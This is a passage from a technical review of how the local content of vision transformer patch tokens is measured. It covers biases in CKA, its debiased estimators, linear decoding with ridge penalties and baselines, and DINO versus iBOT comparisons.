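where Pₓ and Pᵧ are the participation ratios of the two centred matrices. Two sets with a ratio of 50 therefore score 50/195, or 0.26, by chance. For 196 random tokens with equal variance in all 768 directions, the participation ratio is about 156, and two unrelated sets score about 0.80. With 10,000 examples the chance score falls to about 0.07. Chance overlap also shrinks when a dominant direction appears, so the ordinary score can fall between layers for this reason alone.

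Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show with real data how misleading this can be. They compared the layers of two convolutional networks with human brain recordings of the same images. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers even after they shuffled the recordings so that images and responses no longer matched. For recordings from magnetic sensors, the shuffled and correct orders gave equal scores. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to language model representations could raise ordinary CKA. The formula suggests that this happens because noise raises the participation ratio.

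The usual remedy, by Song and colleagues, sets the diagonals of the original tables to zero and then corrects for the centring. Write K̃ and L̃ for the tables without their diagonals, k and l for their row sums, and S(K̃) and S(L̃) for the sums of all entries. The estimate of HSIC is

[Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + S(K̃)S(L̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. Its values range from −1 to 1 and average about zero for unrelated data. In Murphy and colleagues' study, debiased CKA was near zero for all shuffled recordings and slightly positive only for correctly ordered brain scans.

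For centred tokens of equal length, the correction subtracts exactly the overlap that would remain after random shuffling. With it, NOISE correctly scores below DOMINANT. The score for DOMINANT drops to 0.08 because the correction assumes a random sample, while its 196 tokens are exactly balanced by design. With more tokens of the same design, both estimators approach 0.14. The score of 0.99 between DOMINANT and STRIPPED hardly changes because it was not due to chance.

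Debiased CKA still has some bias because it divides one estimate by others. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found a larger error when the columns are also a sample, as when electrodes record only some of a brain's neurons. This error makes the score too low, especially for representations with many dimensions. If two representations each have a participation ratio of 50 and only 50 coordinates of each are recorded, their approximation gives a score about half the true value. This rarely matters for a vision transformer, whose coordinates are all available, unless someone uses a random subset to save computation.

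Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study the distance between the two centred tables instead of the cosine, because the squared distance has an unbiased estimator. That estimator's error doesn't grow with the complexity of the images, but they do not claim that the distance is better in general. The distance would not help here, because weighting by variance is part of its definition and better estimation cannot correct that. With large samples, and without dividing by the number of coordinates, BASE is at a distance of 10 from NOISE and 50 from DOMINANT.

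### Matching final tokens to input patches

The most direct use of CKA on local content is an experiment in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021). Across many images, they compared the final-block token at one grid position with the input patch at one position. They repeated this for every patch position to map where in the input each token had its best match. They used an approximation of the debiased estimator on 10,240 images, in batches of 1,024, and averaged 20 repetitions. Using smaller batches and fewer images made no noticeable difference.

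In vision transformers that classify from a CLS token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the edge were also similar to other positions along the edge. In a ResNet, the final features were similar to a broad region of the input, though earlier layers were better localised.

Raghu and colleagues suspected that the training method was responsible, because a ResNet classifies from the average of its final features. When they trained a vision transformer with average pooling instead of a CLS token, its tokens were far less localised. This makes sense, since average pooling trains every patch token to contribute directly to the class prediction.

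The result for CLS-trained models is good evidence that the final tokens kept some information about their own patches. If all the tokens of an image were identical, they would all have the same map, but the maps differed and peaked in the right places. Position vectors and any vector shared by all images can't produce this match, because they are constant at a given position and centring removes them.

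The maps do not show that the tokens retained texture or edges, because CKA can be high when only brightness survives. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so overall brightness and colour account for much of a patch's variance. Suppose brightness accounts for 80% of the pixel variance and ten finer patterns account for 2% each. Tokens that retained only brightness would still have a CKA of 0.997 with their patches.

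For the models with average pooling, it is unclear whether local content was erased or compressed. Suppose a token contains its patch's fifty local values exactly, plus one strong direction that describes the whole image. Its CKA with those values is only 0.14, as with DOMINANT. The image-level direction may also correlate weakly with patches everywhere, which would flatten the map further. Raghu and colleagues also trained class-label probes on single tokens, but these test for information about the whole image. Decoding each patch's colour or edges from its token would distinguish erasure from compression.

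Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, applied the same kind of map to VMamba and MambaOut, two attention-free image models that classify from an average of their tokens. They compared versions trained for classification with versions fine-tuned for segmentation. They conclude that VMamba reorganised more readily into spatially selective features when the training task required a prediction for every location. This supports the view that localisation depends heavily on the training objective.

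### Comparisons between layers

Most published CKA results compare whole layers over a set of images. Raghu and colleagues found that early and late layers were much more alike in vision transformers than in ResNets. When they trained models without residual connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to those after it. Removing the connections from a middle block also lowered accuracy by 4%. Residual connections evidently carry much of the early layers' representation forward, but the test sets show that high similarity could come from a few strong directions while weaker local content disappears.

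Low similarity is not reliable evidence of lost content either. Yu and Park found that VMamba's final blocks had low CKA with its earlier blocks, whereas MambaOut's layers stayed similar throughout. Yet the frozen networks performed almost equally well on segmentation, with 40.2 mIoU for VMamba and 40.7 for MambaOut. After full fine-tuning, VMamba scored 47.9 and MambaOut 47.1.

Kapil and Upla followed a small vision transformer through 100 epochs of training on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The average CKA between layers fell quickly at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as growing specialisation of the layers. They had earlier found that variance spreads over more directions during training, which suggests another explanation. If a few strong directions run through all layers at the start, CKA is high even if the layers differ in the weaker directions. As the weaker directions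 gain variance, differences that were already present begin to lower the score.

Kornblith and colleagues provide a good model for checking such results. In a convolutional network they had made eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a separate classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This confirmed that the later layers added little for that task, which CKA alone could not have shown.

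### Outliers, manipulation and the case for CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give the most general account of the sensitivity to strong directions. Take a centred set of points and move all but a fraction ρ of them by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the unmoved points' mean / average squared length of all points) × √P,

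where P is the participation ratio of the original set. Apart from a constant shift, DOMINANT is BASE with half of its tokens moved by 2a along d. The local content of each half averages to zero, so the score would go to zero as a increased.

The theorem also covers a single outlier. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues moved one of 10,000 image representations far enough to bring CKA close to zero. In another, they moved a group of representations without crossing class boundaries. CKA again fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still classify both the original and moved representations with over 90% accuracy.

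Patch tokens with large norms can have the same effect in a vision transformer. In the earlier example, where seven tokens of BASE gain a large common component, the CKA with the original falls to 0.04. Scaling every token to norm 1 before computing CKA raises it to about 0.95.

Davari and colleagues then trained networks towards chosen CKA values while preserving their outputs. The accuracy of a small image classifier fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all its layers look similar, and to 85.4% when they made them look different. They could also make the table of layer similarities show a picture of a Christmas tree. In one of the altered networks, part of a single class had moved away from the other points, much as the theorem would suggest.

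These results prove that CKA can fail to track a network's behaviour, but not that it usually does in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA or on work that uses it, since many applications may never involve such changes. They recommend using several measures together. Their warning is still relevant to patch tokens, because ordinary training does produce strong directions and tokens with very large norms.

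The evidence for CKA comes from the task Kornblith and colleagues designed it for, which is matching layers between networks. They trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different random starting points and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in another copy. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and less than 16% for several measures based on canonical correlation, which give less or no weight to variance. The directions with the most variance were evidently consistent between copies. CKA's advantage was smaller in text transformers, where some of the other measures did as well or better depending on where in the block the tokens were taken. Matching layers between networks is also a different task from detecting whether weak local content has survived.

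Another defence is that the choice of measure often makes little difference in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that debiased CKA exaggerated the alignment of brain areas with a few dominant components. The CKA scores still correlated at 0.91 with those of a more common measure, and the main conclusion was the same. However, two measures can agree across brain areas while both miss a low-variance component.

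*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that CKA gives different results on the same data depending on the kernel, estimator and final scaling. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while CKA with a kernel that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. A single image supplies only 196 patches, so scores computed within one image need the debiased estimator and averaging over many images.

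Some researchers prefer measures that give strong directions less weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA, which sums squared singular values, with a score that sums the singular values themselves. On the test sets, the second score is 0.71 both for BASE with DOMINANT and for DOMINANT with STRIPPED. These values are less extreme than 0.14 and 0.99, but they still don't distinguish the set that kept its local content from the one that lost it. Unrelated noise scores about 0.44 against BASE, so the second score also needs a correction for chance.

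Neighbour overlap, which counts how many of a token's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations, does better on one of the comparisons. With ten neighbours per token, about half of those in BASE remain neighbours in DOMINANT, compared with about 5% in NOISE. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that if one representation stretches the distances of another without changing their order, every neighbour stays the same, but CKA can fall.

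*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) found that a single outlier can severely disrupt two popular neighbour measures. Standard implementations use the dot product instead of distance, so one token with a very large norm can become a neighbour of a large share of the others. Computing true distances reduces the problem but does not always remove it.

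## Decoding local content from single tokens

A late layer can have low CKA with the input patches and still encode their texture in low-variance directions. A linear decoder that reads one patch's token at a time tests for this, because it can give the high-variance directions little weight.

### Fitting and scoring a decoder

The researcher runs a frozen model on many images, keeps every patch token at one layer, and computes the property of interest from each patch's pixels. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 images from the ImageNet training set, fitted decoders on half of the images and scored them on the other half. Their target for each patch was a list of 122 numbers describing its colour, edges and texture. With 196 patches per image, each half supplied 1.96 million token-target pairs.

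For each layer, they find the matrix W that minimizes

(1/N) Σⱼ |yⱼ − Wᵀxⱼ|² + λ|W|².

Here N is the number of pairs, xⱼ is a token with each coordinate standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and yⱼ is the corresponding target minus the average target. The first term is the average squared error. The second, the ridge penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. The exact solution is W = (C + λI)⁻¹B, where C is the covariance matrix of the tokens and B is the covariance between tokens and targets.

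The score is R², computed on the held-out images as one minus the ratio of mean squared error to the target's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, one that does only as well as always predicting the target's mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Scoring on held-out images prevents chance fits from counting as content. A decoder fitted to predict the patches' local values from the 196 tokens of a single NOISE image would explain about 26% of the variance in that image by chance, and its R² on new images would be about −0.35. With thousands of training images, both numbers approach zero. The split must also keep all patches of an image on the same side, because neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other.

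With enough images and a small penalty, R² for the patches' local values is 1 for BASE, SHARED and DOMINANT and 0 for NOISE and STRIPPED. None of the earlier measures is correct for all five. But these test sets are easy because their content is linear, noise-free and stored along the same directions in every image. On real tokens, the result depends on several choices.

### Choosing the target

How a researcher expresses a property as numbers can determine whether a linear decoder finds it. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers represent the orientation of striped patterns, predicts the sine and cosine of twice the angle, because stripes at 1° and 179° look almost the same even though the numbers are far apart. Decodability exceeded 95% in every model and layer tested, including layers whose overall similarity structure no longer followed orientation. The paper concludes that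 orientation had stopped organizing the geometry of these layers but remained decodable, which is compression in the sense used here. But the decoders read an average over all patch tokens, so the result concerns whole images.

When the target has several parts, R² also depends on how they are averaged. Suppose again that brightness accounts for 80% of a patch's pixel variance and ten finer patterns account for 2% each. If a token retains only brightness, R² is 0.80 when computed on total squared error, but 0.09 when computed for each part and then averaged. Weng and colleagues average over parts, so high-variance parts do not dominate their scores.

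A target computed from one patch can also be predictable from the rest of the image. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026), a decoder used the average patch token to predict the image's mean intensity with an R² of 0.735, but coarse spatial detail with an R² of only 0.038. Completely homogenized tokens could therefore still predict part of each patch's brightness. If 60% of the variance in patch brightness lies between images, tokens that encode only the image's average brightness would reach an R² of 0.60.

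As a shuffled baseline, we assign each patch the target of a random patch from the same image and refit the decoder. This decoder can still learn the image's average target, so only the original decoder's improvement over the baseline score reflects information specific to the patch.

Two other baselines account for more local regularities. A decoder that receives only a patch's position can learn that the top of a photograph is often blue. A decoder that predicts a patch from the token next to it measures how much smoothness alone explains. If the brightness of adjacent patches has a correlation of 0.8, a token that encodes only its neighbour's brightness gives an R² of 0.64. Weng and colleagues report neither baseline, but they mainly compare pairs of models on the same images, where both models benefit from the same regularities. An R² of 0.5 reported without such a comparison would be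 much harder to interpret.

### The bias term

A bias term lets the decoder cancel a vector shared by all images. The decoder does not need one in SHARED, because m is at right angles to the local content. If m instead pointed along one of the fifty local directions, the coordinate along that direction would be about 10.8 (m's squared length is about 117) plus a local value of variance 1. A decoder with a bias would recover this value exactly, but the best R² without one would be 1/118, or about 0.008, so the value would appear erased.

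The other 49 values remain fully decodable, so omitting the bias usually lowers decoding accuracy only slightly. The loss is larger if the affected direction encodes something important, such as brightness, or if the shared vector varies between images. Weng and colleagues centre both tokens and targets before the fit, which has the same effect as including a bias.

### When compression becomes erasure

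The ridge penalty makes weak directions harder to decode. Suppose a direction with variance v encodes one target value exactly and is uncorrelated with the others. The ridge solution then predicts v/(v + λ) times the true value, so

R² = 1 − (λ/(v + λ))².

R² is 0.99 if v is ten times λ, 0.75 if they are equal, and 0.17 if v is a tenth of λ. A researcher who uses the same penalty for every layer can therefore conclude that information was erased when it was only compressed. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by standardizing the tokens and setting λ to 0.001. At that setting, a direction loses a quarter of its R² only when its variance falls to 0.001. Fifty directions with that variance would together hold less than 0.01% of the total variance of a 768-dimensional token.

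Unlike the penalty, noise in the token itself sets a limit that no linear decoder can overcome. If the noise along the same direction has variance n, the best possible R² is v/(v + n). With v = 1 and n = 0.001, R² is 0.999. It falls to 0.91 if the local part becomes ten times shorter. If the local part becomes a hundred times shorter, R² falls to 0.09, and the local content is lost for most purposes.

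The table shows the results of both formulas on the test token sets. Every token was first scaled to length 1, so that a larger added component leaves less length for local content.

| Set | Local content | Neither | Penalty λ = 0.01 | Noise n = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | kept | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SHARED | kept | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| DOMINANT | kept | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| NOISE | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
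| STRIPPED | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trained network produces the same tokens each time it processes an image, apart from small numerical differences, so most of the "noise" in this sense is other content. An update that varies along a direction encoding local content obscures that content. A decoder can subtract this interference only if it can estimate the interference from other directions in the token.

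Limited numerical precision also loses local information through rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so a coordinate that holds 42 plus a local value of variance 1 loses only about 0.5% of the local variance. Around 1,000 the spacing is 4, and a linear decoder recovers only about a quarter of the local variance. Only coordinates with large values lose much, so a long shared vector does little harm if it is spread over hundreds of coordinates or concentrated in a few that hold little local content.

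In *A Patch is More Than a Token*, Wang and Ma (2026) computed DINOv3 features partly in BF16 and then converted them to 32-bit numbers. The conversion prevents further rounding but cannot restore the digits already lost.

### Reconstructing the patch embeddings

In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, Krishna Kumar used two decoders to reconstruct the initial patch embeddings, without the position vector, from the patch tokens at every block of the models whose similarities appear above. The self-only decoder multiplies each token by one learned matrix. The all-token decoder also mixes the results across the 196 patches with a second matrix, so each reconstruction can draw on other tokens. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always outputs zeros.

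For ViT-B, the scores compare with the raw cosine as follows.

| Block | Self-only score | All-token score | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.577 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| 6 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.462 |
| 11 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.686 |

Most of the drop in the self-only score happens before the tokens become similar. Between blocks 1 and 8, the score falls from 0.566 to 0.104 while the cosine stays between 0.21 and 0.25. Over the last three blocks, the cosine climbs to 0.686, but the score falls only to 0.054. Block 0 has the highest score and a higher cosine than any later block except the last.

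The score was already low by block 8, so proportional changes are a fairer comparison, and they lead to the same conclusion. The score falls by about a fifth per block both between blocks 1 and 8 and afterwards. If token convergence were destroying input detail, this rate should have increased after block 8.

ViT-L shows the same pattern. Its self-only score falls from 0.621 at block 6 to 0.235 at block 16, while the raw cosine is nearly the same at both blocks (0.209 and 0.207). By block 23, the cosine has risen to 0.481 and the score has fallen more slowly, to 0.143.

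The scores measure input detail, which is only one kind of local content. A token that no longer encodes exact pixel values can still encode that its patch shows part of a wheel. Krishna Kumar also trained a linear classifier on the CLS token of ViT-B, and its accuracy rose from 11% at block 1 to 60% at block 8. The network evidently replaced pixel detail with information about objects over these blocks, but the CLS result does not show how much of that information each patch token held.

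Simple averaging over patches also does not seem to explain the low final score. If every final token had become a copy of its image's average embedding, the score would be about 0.54, the mean's share of the embeddings' squared length. That is ten times the actual score, so little of even the image's average input embedding can be decoded linearly from its final tokens.

Small scores are uncertain because of details of the method. The published formula has no bias term, which could lower the scores. Comparing with zeros instead of the average embedding could raise them, since reproducing the average then counts toward the score. Krishna Kumar also trained the decoders step by step, with early stopping and a weight penalty, instead of solving for the best weights. Such training can stop before the decoder makes use of weak directions, which would make compressed content appear lost.

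As a control, Krishna Kumar shuffled the target embeddings within each image and retrained the decoders. The retrained decoders' error rose almost to that of the decoder that outputs zeros, so the main results depend on matching tokens to the right patches. For ViT-B, the shuffled error was lower than the zero decoder's by 0.035 on average, which Krishna Kumar attributes to statistical structure that survives shuffling. If this difference is on the same scale as the scores, it is small compared with the score of 0.566 at block 1 but more than half the score of 0.054 at block 11. Position and neighbour baselines are missing here too.

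In ViT-B, the all-token decoder scores only 0.004 to 0.026 higher than the self-only decoder. This small gain is weak evidence that patch details have not moved to other tokens, because the decoder mixes tokens in the same way for every image, while attention moves information along routes that depend on the image. In ViT-S, the all-token decoder scores 0.001 lower than the self-only decoder in the last two blocks. Krishna Kumar suggests that mixing has become harmful, but the all-token decoder could match the self-only one by leaving the tokens unmixed, so the deficit must come from how the decoder was fitted.

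### Predicting the image's class from one patch

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the final classifier of a ViT-B/16, which normally takes the CLS token as input, to each patch token without retraining. Single patches gave the right ImageNet class 75.75% of the time on average, and the best patch 80.16%, compared with 84.20% for the CLS token. From this they conclude that the last layer mixes the tokens until all of them contain "roughly identical information".

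A variant of SHARED shows why this does not follow. In this variant, each image class has its own vector m, still at right angles to the local content, which is added to every token of an image of that class. A linear classifier can now read the class from any patch, and a linear decoder recovers the patch's local values as well as before. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only about ten bits, which leaves plenty of room for local content in a token of 768 numbers.

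The accuracies suggest that the tokens differ, since the best patch scored more than four points above the average and identical tokens would all perform equally well. Two tokens that lead to the same top class can still differ in many other ways.

Ghiasi and colleagues also ran a more direct test of locality. For individual MLP features, they selected the images with the strongest responses, blacked out all patches where the feature was inactive, and then blacked out a growing share of the active ones. The number of active patches fell in proportion in every layer except the last, so in that layer the response at a patch no longer depended mainly on that patch's pixels. This is good evidence that the strongest features become global. However, the experiment does not test weaker local content, and blacked-out patches are unlike the model's usual input.

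Raghu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about models trained with a CLS token. They trained linear classifiers on single tokens of a ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. Classifiers trained on patch tokens did poorly when the model had a CLS token, but well when the model averaged its tokens to classify images. In the averaging model, a classifier trained on one token from the last layer was about as accurate as one trained on all of them pooled. They infer that the tokens remain local in the CLS model and become similar and global in the averaging model.

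The two studies used different models and training data. Ghiasi and colleagues also applied an already trained classifier, while Raghu and colleagues trained one on few examples, which is harder when class information makes up a small part of the token. But class accuracy, whether high or low, doesn't measure local content. For example, STRIPPED predicts neither the class nor anything about the patch.

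Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, tested single tokens for global and position information. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of patch tokens are outliers with roughly ten times the norm of ordinary tokens. A classifier given one random ordinary token per image reached 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet. A linear decoder also identified the exact grid position of ordinary tokens 41.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.79. Global and position information therefore coexist in the same tokens. Position is not strictly local content, but a decoder could not recover it from fully homogenized tokens.

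The long tokens had more global and less local information. A classifier given a single long token reached 69.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 85.2% on car models, compared with 10.8% on cars for an ordinary token. Accuracy in predicting the patch's position was lower for long tokens, at 22.8%. The error in reconstructing the patch's pixels was 25.23 for long tokens and 18.38 for ordinary ones, even though long tokens tend to occur in uniform areas, where the pixels should be easier to predict. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model discards local information in these tokens and reuses them for global computation.

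The decoding results support a weaker claim. Darcet and colleagues describe one linear model for each task. If they fitted it on all tokens together, about 98% of the training data came from ordinary tokens, and weights that suit ordinary tokens may fail on much longer tokens. A decoder fitted only on long tokens would show whether the information is missing or stored differently. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) gives some reason to run this test. It finds that DINOv2's long tokens are more strongly associated with structure and texture than register tokens are. Register tokens are extra tokens that Darcet and colleagues added to take over the global role.

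*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) repeats the position and pixel tests on other architectures, but counts the longest 2% of tokens as outliers. That rule labels some tokens as outliers even in a model where none are unusually long, so a small difference between the outliers and the other tokens may only mean that the model has no real outliers.

Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference about models that answer questions about images. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, they trained a separate classifier for each token position to predict properties like the most common object in the image. They conclude that each token represents all objects to some extent, which limits specialization. But these properties belong to the whole image, so success at every position shows only that the tokens share some information. Although the paper calls the method linear probing,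 the classifiers were small neural networks with two hidden layers, so they may find information that a linear decoder would miss.

### What the model's own attention can read

An outside decoder can be fitted to the tokens, while the next block has to use the weights it learned in training. As the discussion of the relative residual showed, a component shared by all the keys adds the same amount to each of a query's attention scores, so in exact arithmetic it doesn't change the attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proves that a learned bias added to every key is redundant for the same reason. *WildCat* (2026) uses this property to subtract the mean key before computing a fast approximation of attention.

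The shared component does not affect the attention weights through the keys, but it still influences the queries. It also reaches every output through the values, the transformed tokens that attention averages. Because the weights add up to one, averaging the values preserves the component they share.

The cancellation is also imperfect in low precision. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large component shared by the keys of language models causes substantial numerical errors. To reduce these errors, its method subtracts an approximate average from the keys before computing the scores.

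A more basic difficulty is that layer normalization fixes the tokens' length, so the patch-specific term in the attention scores shrinks as the mean's share grows. This term is 30% of its BASE value in SHARED, and 1% when the mean's share is 99%.

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes the effect of such scaling on attention as a change of temperature, which controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Suppose this term favours one token over another by 3 units in BASE, which gives a weight ratio of about 20 to 1. In SHARED the difference is 0.9 and the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. With a mean share of 99%, the weights are almost equal. The model can compensate with larger query and key weights, or with gains that reduce the coordinates where m is large. The decoding score doesn't show whether a trained model has done so, and checking would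 require examining its weights.

### Interpreting failure and success

When a linear decoder fails, the content may still be present in nonlinear form. Suppose a network stores each local value multiplied by +1 in half of the images and by −1 in the other half, and stores the sign separately in every token. The correlation between the stored and true values is then zero across the dataset, so a linear decoder fails, but multiplying the stored value by the sign recovers the true value exactly. Also fitting a small nonlinear decoder can reveal such cases, though its failure would not prove that the content is absent.

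Information that is hard to decode at one stage can become easy to decode later. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs* (2026) used greyscale images to test whether an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, was linearly decodable from the hidden states of vision-language models. In one model, accuracy was low at the vision encoder's output but much higher after the next component, which condenses that output for the language model. This component receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have held enough information to identify the objects. Greyscale images do not contain the colour, but later computation could supply it from knowledge stored in the weights. The paper therefore interprets the low score as poor linear access, not as evidence that the encoder had lost information about the objects.

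A decoding failure also applies only to the token from one pass through the model. Wang and Ma recorded how frozen DINOv3 models represented the same patch in 16 additional crops that varied in scale, position and surrounding context. Used directly, these extra representations beat the usual token in 21 of 24 comparisons across six tasks and four model sizes. A model can therefore extract more about a patch than its usual token makes available. The extra information may not have been in the usual token at all, because each crop gives the model a new input and another round of computation.

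A decoder can predict a patch's colour by inferring it from other information in the token. If a token encodes "banana", a decoder can predict yellow even if the token holds no trace of the patch's actual colour. Unusual examples, such as green bananas, and artificially recoloured images help to distinguish this kind of inference from reading colour stored in the token.

Successful decoding also does not show that the model uses the information. In Huang and Chang's shape-counting model, for example, swapping the tokens from which a decoder could read the count left the answer unchanged. Even for an outside user, decodability guarantees only that a fitted linear readout will work. Weng and colleagues point out that a token can encode its patch's colour and texture without preserving the similarities needed to find the same patch in another view.

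## Self-supervised models on which the measures disagree

Linear decoding gave the right answer for all five test token sets, while every other measure failed on at least one. We don't know the right answer for trained models, but we can check whether the measures lead to the same conclusion. Weng and colleagues applied linear decoding, effective rank and a test of patch matching to the same eight models, and no two of these measures led to the same conclusion.

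### DINO with and without masked patches

DINO trains a network without labels. One copy of the network (the student) learns to match the output of a second copy (the teacher) across several crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The loss uses only the CLS token, so it does not specify what a patch token should contain.

iBOT adds a loss for patch tokens. The student receives a crop with some patches masked and has to predict the teacher's output at those positions, while the teacher receives the whole crop. That output is a set of probabilities over learned categories, 131,072 of them in these experiments. The student can therefore predict it well without keeping pixel details that make no difference to the category. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both use the two losses together.

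Weng and colleagues trained vision transformers of four sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H) on ImageNet for 300 epochs, once with DINO alone and once with iBOT added. Within each size, all other settings were the same. They then fitted linear decoders to the frozen patch tokens at several depths to predict 122 targets for each patch, which fall into six groups.

| Target | Numbers per patch |
|---|---|
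| Average colour | 3 |
| Histogram of values in each colour channel | 24 |
| Directions of edges | 9 |
| Strength of coarse and fine patterns | 6 |
| Texture, from comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours | 16 |
| Main principal components of the raw pixels | 64 |

As a check, they ran the same decoder on MAE and SimMIM, two models that learn by reconstructing masked pixels. In deep layers, both models scored high for average colour and raw pixels, as expected if the decoder detects local content.

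For the matching test, Weng and colleagues cut four crops from each of 157 photographs, each covering about 10% of the area, and enlarged them to the model's input size. For each crop token, they then found the token of the whole photograph with the highest cosine similarity. A match counts as correct if it lies anywhere inside the region the crop came from, so random matching would succeed about 10% of the time. Enlarging the crop magnifies its content about threefold. Tokens therefore do well on the test if they stay similar when scale and surroundings change, which is different from recording the patch's exact pixels.

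### What each measure alone would suggest

The table shows the effect of adding iBOT. The effective rank is a percentage of the number of patches, and the segmentation scores are mIoU on the VOC 2012 dataset.

| Model | Effective rank | Appearance decoding, last block | Correct matches | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.1 → 62.9 | little change | −11.8 points | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| ViT-B | 70.6 → 62.4 | little change | −16.9 points | 65.6 → 67.9 |
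| ViT-L | 66.4 → 58.8 | lower for all six groups | +3.3 points | 71.9 → 79.6 |
| ViT-H | 63.9 → 54.6 | lower for all six groups | +4.0 points | 72.9 → 82.0 |

iBOT appears to damage the tokens at every model size when judged only by effective rank, and to improve them at every size when judged only by segmentation. Both effects appear largest in ViT-H. With patch matching alone, iBOT appears to harm small models and help large ones. With appearance decoding alone, it appears harmless in small models and harmful in large ones.

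The fall in rank is the hardest of these results to interpret. Weng and colleagues did not centre the tokens, and they used the singular values without squaring them. In ViT-B, the effective rank falls from about 138 to 122, which a shared mean component alone could cause. If tokens vary equally along 138 directions, adding the same vector to every token lowers the effective rank to 122 when that vector makes up 53% of the resulting squared length. A linear decoder could still recover all the information it could before. Weng and colleagues also warn that a lower rank does not show which information, if any, a model has lost.

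In the small models, appearance remains decodable, but cosine similarity picks out the wrong patches. A strong direction like the one in DOMINANT would have this effect, and similarity maps from ViT-B fit this explanation. With DINO alone, the maps distinguish structures such as the windows of a building. With iBOT, the similar area extends over much of the building, as if a strong "building" component outweighed the differences within it.

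Video tracking, which also relies on cosines between patch tokens, got worse too. With iBOT, ViT-B was more likely to swap two dogs when they overlapped, and its DAVIS benchmark score fell from 61.8 to 55.5. If strong category directions caused this, weakening them before computing the cosines should restore some of the lost matches. But matching may also depend on content that the six groups of targets do not cover.

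In ViT-L and ViT-H, decodable appearance was lost mostly in deep layers, and some scores rose slightly in earlier blocks. The segmentation readout combined tokens from four depths, so it could draw on information that was missing from the last block. Matching can also improve despite the loss, because fine edges and texture change when a crop is magnified.

These decoders can recover information from even weak directions, so the lower decoding scores are probably not due to appearance information making up a smaller share of the token's length. The scores may be lower because other content now overlaps with the appearance information, because the token encodes that information nonlinearly, or because part of it is gone. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not prove the information was removed.

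Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The switch between ViT-B and ViT-L may also have causes other than size. The two larger models skipped blocks at random more often during training, and ViT-H used half the batch size of the others.

### When similarity and harm rise together

Adding the iBOT loss can lower effective rank while segmentation improves. During the training of *DINOv3*, by contrast, segmentation got worse after about 200,000 iterations as the cosine similarity between patch tokens and the CLS token rose. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, segmentation eventually fell below its early level. Segmentation also declined in a smaller model, the same size as the largest DINOv2.

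At 200,000 iterations, maps of the cosine similarity between one patch and all others were smooth, with high values mainly near the chosen patch. By 600,000 iterations, many unrelated patches also had high values.

Some of the added similarity may be harmless. During training, a few coordinates of the 6.7-billion-parameter model took on very large values that were nearly the same for all patches and images. This is a shared mean component like the one in SHARED, and it raises the cosine between patch tokens. Removing these coordinates from the trained model changed performance very little, and the final layer normalization also scales them down. However, penalizing them during training made the model worse.

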